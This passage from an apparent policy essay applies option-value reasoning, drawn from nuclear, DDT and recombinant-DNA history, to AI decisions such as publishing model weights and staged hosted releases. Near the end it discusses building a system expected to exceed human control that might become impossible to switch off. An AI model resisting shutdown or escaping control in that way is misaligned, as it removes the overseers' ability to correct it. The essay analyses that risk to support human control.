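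The record is less reassuring for hazards that regulators can't contain. Morone and Woodhouse call recombinant DNA the easiest of their five cases because scientists could contain the danger and test it. Trial and error with pesticides worked better than Morone and Woodhouse had expected, but persuasive evidence against DDT took about 25 years to build up. When they wrote, no country had done more about the greenhouse effect than research it. They also acknowledge that the United States may have been lucky, or that some of the harm may not have appeared yet.

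According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge preferred many small units to a few very large ones. This approach also adds costs. A health service that uses different AI suppliers in different regions can drop one without closing every clinic, but it has to pay for several sets of contracts and safety checks.

### When one small step crosses a threshold

Nuclear power shows how a series of small steps can go wrong. Early American reactors relied on containment, a building strong enough to withstand the worst accident designers thought credible. As manufacturers built larger reactors, regulators could no longer count on containment, and from the mid-1960s they concentrated on preventing accidents instead. Each increase in size could look modest, but together the increases removed the protection that had made mistakes tolerable.

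The change also reduced learning. Because regulators now meant to prevent any reactor core from melting, research into how a melting core behaves stopped. Two decades later, according to Morone and Woodhouse, experts still didn't know how much radioactive material a meltdown would release.

Step-by-step review can miss such a threshold. Suppose an AI company plans ten equal increases in a model's abilities, and there is a 40% chance that one of them, equally likely to be any of the ten, crosses a line beyond which the damage is permanent. The first increase has a 4% chance of crossing it. Each time an increase proves safe, the risk of the next one rises slightly, reaching 5% at the sixth. Reviewers who approve any step with a risk below 5% will therefore approve the first five, which together have a 20% chance of crossing the line.

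Safe steps are also misleading evidence here. After nine safe steps, the chance that the line exists at all has fallen from 40% to about 6%, but the chance that the next step crosses it has risen from 4% to about 6%, because only one place remains where the line could be. The company can therefore be right to feel more confident about the whole programme even though the next step is the most dangerous one.

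The company can still take the ten steps one at a time, but somebody should examine the whole series before it begins, decide how much total risk is acceptable, and set a stopping point while the company can still stop without losing much.

### Permanent trifles and reversible giants

Irreversibility alone isn't enough reason to treat a decision as fundamental. Publishing the weights of a small model that identifies birdsong is as permanent as publishing those of a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence). If the amounts in the release example were in thousands of dollars, a review that settled the matter at once would be worth at most $16,000, and a few board meetings could cost more than that.

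A decision also doesn't have to be irreversible to be fundamental. If the amounts were in billions of dollars and the company could withdraw the system for $25 billion, the same review would be worth $6 billion, even though the company could afford to withdraw the system. A government that lets an AI system decide who receives welfare benefits can go back to human officials, but mistakes could reach millions of people before it does. Its decision also shapes many later ones about staff, records and appeals, which makes it fundamental even if a new minister could reverse it.

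### A five-part test

The arguments so far suggest asking five questions about a decision. The stakes and how hard the decision would be to reverse mainly determine how widely to examine it, and the other three questions mainly determine when to act.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How large are the stakes, including harm to other people? | Larger stakes justify a more expensive survey |
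| What would reversal cost, including harm done before anyone acts? | Cheap correction can replace analysis |
| Will anyone learn something in time, and act on it? | Otherwise waiting gains nothing |
| Can somebody else destroy the option? | A rival's release may make restraint useless |
| What does delay lose? | The loss may exceed the value of learning |

The last three combine in a way that is easy to miss. In the release example, let L be the expected loss that the company could avoid by learning first, which is 20, and let G be what it loses by delay, which is 10. Let q be the probability that it acts on bad news, and h the probability that a rival releases the system anyway. If q and h are independent, waiting is better than releasing now when

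q × (1 − h) × L > G.

Suppose q is 70% and h is 30%. Either weakness alone would leave waiting worth 30, comfortably more than the 26 from releasing now. Together they bring it down to 25.8. A board that checks each of the three questions separately could find every answer satisfactory and still be wrong to wait. (If releasing now would do more harm than good, the company should compare waiting with never releasing instead.)

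A very bad answer to one question can outweigh good answers to the rest, so the test doesn't produce a score. Three AI decisions show how the test works.

Publishing a frontier model's weights cannot be reversed, and the stakes are high if the model can do dangerous things that no open model can. In that case, the developer should treat publication as a fundamental decision.

Hosting the model first lets the developer learn from its use and reduces what the developer loses by waiting. Suppose hosting earns the developer 6 of the immediate gain of 10 and does no lasting harm. Waiting then loses only 4, so it is better whenever q × (1 − h) is above 20%, rather than above 50%.

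The main weakness of the option-value argument is that a developer has limited control over the option. Open models have recently matched closed ones after two to six months, so a developer that withholds its weights can't count on keeping a model's abilities out of public hands for much longer than that. A delay is useful if people can finish tests or fix vulnerable software in that time. If nobody plans to do such work, there is little reason to wait, though there may still be good reason to refuse to publish. An ordinary release process is enough for a model that adds almost nothing to what people can already download, provided somebody tracks the cumulative effect of all the releases.

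A company that releases a hosted model to 1% of its customers can usually switch it off the same day. The company can learn some of what it needs to know only through use, such as what customers will try to do with the model. Both of Morone and Woodhouse's conditions for trial and error hold if the harm is small and shows up quickly, so a limited hosted release is a good candidate for an incremental decision.

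The company still needs precautions, because its ability to correct mistakes depends on them. Before it starts, it should limit the number of users, decide who will watch for problems and what they will look for, and practise switching the model off. It doesn't need a wide survey of alternatives, which would mostly delay what it learns from starting.

That conclusion doesn't hold if a single user could do all the damage. A later expansion to hundreds of millions of people may also deserve to be treated as a fundamental decision, even though the company could still reverse it.

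A developer that starts building a system expected to exceed human control can easily reverse that decision on the first day, by cancelling the project and using its computers for something else. A test applied only to that day would classify the decision as ordinary. But the finished system might be impossible to switch off, and nobody knows at what point in its development that would become true. The test should therefore consider how hard it would be to reverse the decision once the system is finished, discounted by the chance that somebody stops the project in time.

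That chance probably falls as the project advances, because of the "rational escalation" that Adner describes. This is a strong reason to make the fundamental decision at the beginning, when refusal is most credible, and to include governments and the public in it, since they would bear most of the loss.

Small steps alone are not enough for AI. Developers can study weaker systems and keep them in isolated computing environments, much as biologists did with altered bacteria. They can also rehearse emergencies, as pilots do for situations too dangerous to learn from by trial and error. But weaker systems may not show the dangers of stronger ones, so the precautions that made trial and error workable for recombinant DNA might fail with stronger AI systems, where they matter most.

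A wide survey is worth more in this case. If the bad outcome in the release example is worth −500, building has a negative expected value, so without further learning the best known plan is to refuse, which is worth 0. A 50% chance of finding a plan worth 40, such as building narrower systems that people can still switch off, is then worth 20 instead of 7.

Delay can also do serious harm, because people may die waiting for cures and a rival may build the system first. A rival's progress can make one company's refusal ineffective, which is a reason to consider an agreement among rivals, but it doesn't make the system any safer. On these assumptions, the developer should not start until it has evidence that people could keep control and a way of stopping that doesn't depend on its own willingness to stop. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely will reject these assumptions, and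 should say what evidence would change their mind.

### What option value can't settle

The calculations add up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. If the company's shareholders get the +60 and hospital patients suffer the −50, the expected value of releasing is the same as if one group got both. Compensation could partly make up for some harms, but not for death. A release can therefore be unfair even if its expected value is high, and better information about its effects won't change that.

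Option value doesn't determine who should decide either. A developer knows most about its model, a government can bind rival developers, and the people at risk have the most reason to take the losses seriously. They may all agree on the estimates and still disagree about who has the right to accept a risk on everyone else's behalf. A wider survey of alternatives helps only if those conducting it include options they would rather not consider.

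It is also hard to verify that the probability of an accident is low enough. In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed, as part of a safety goal, that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. Morone and Woodhouse calculate that, for a reactor with 200 people living within a mile, this meant a yearly chance of at most 1 in 10,000 of an accident that killed one of them. An industry with 100 reactors would have to run them for hundreds of years to show that it met the goal.

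Engineers could instead estimate the chance of each failure that might lead to an accident and combine the results, but they could never be sure they had thought of every way an accident could happen. Critics also disputed the goal. Another part of it, on cancer deaths, would have allowed 13,500 deaths over 30 years from 150 reactors. Both the facts and the values were too unsettled for a number to end the argument. Estimates of the risk from advanced AI are based on less experience than the estimates for reactors were.

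An analyst who can't estimate a probability can still work out the threshold at which the decision would change. In the release example, waiting is best whenever the chance of the bad case is above 20%, so people who put it at 30% and at 90% can agree to wait. Someone who puts it at 5% would disagree, and they can't settle who is right by doing more arithmetic.

Another possible rule is to assume the worst, and Morone and Woodhouse recommend leaning that way when a catastrophe is possible. But the rule needs a limit. The Delaney Clause, an American food law, prohibited any additive that caused cancer in animals, no matter how weak the effect or how small the amount. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, they could find something suspect in almost every food, and regulators rarely applied the law.
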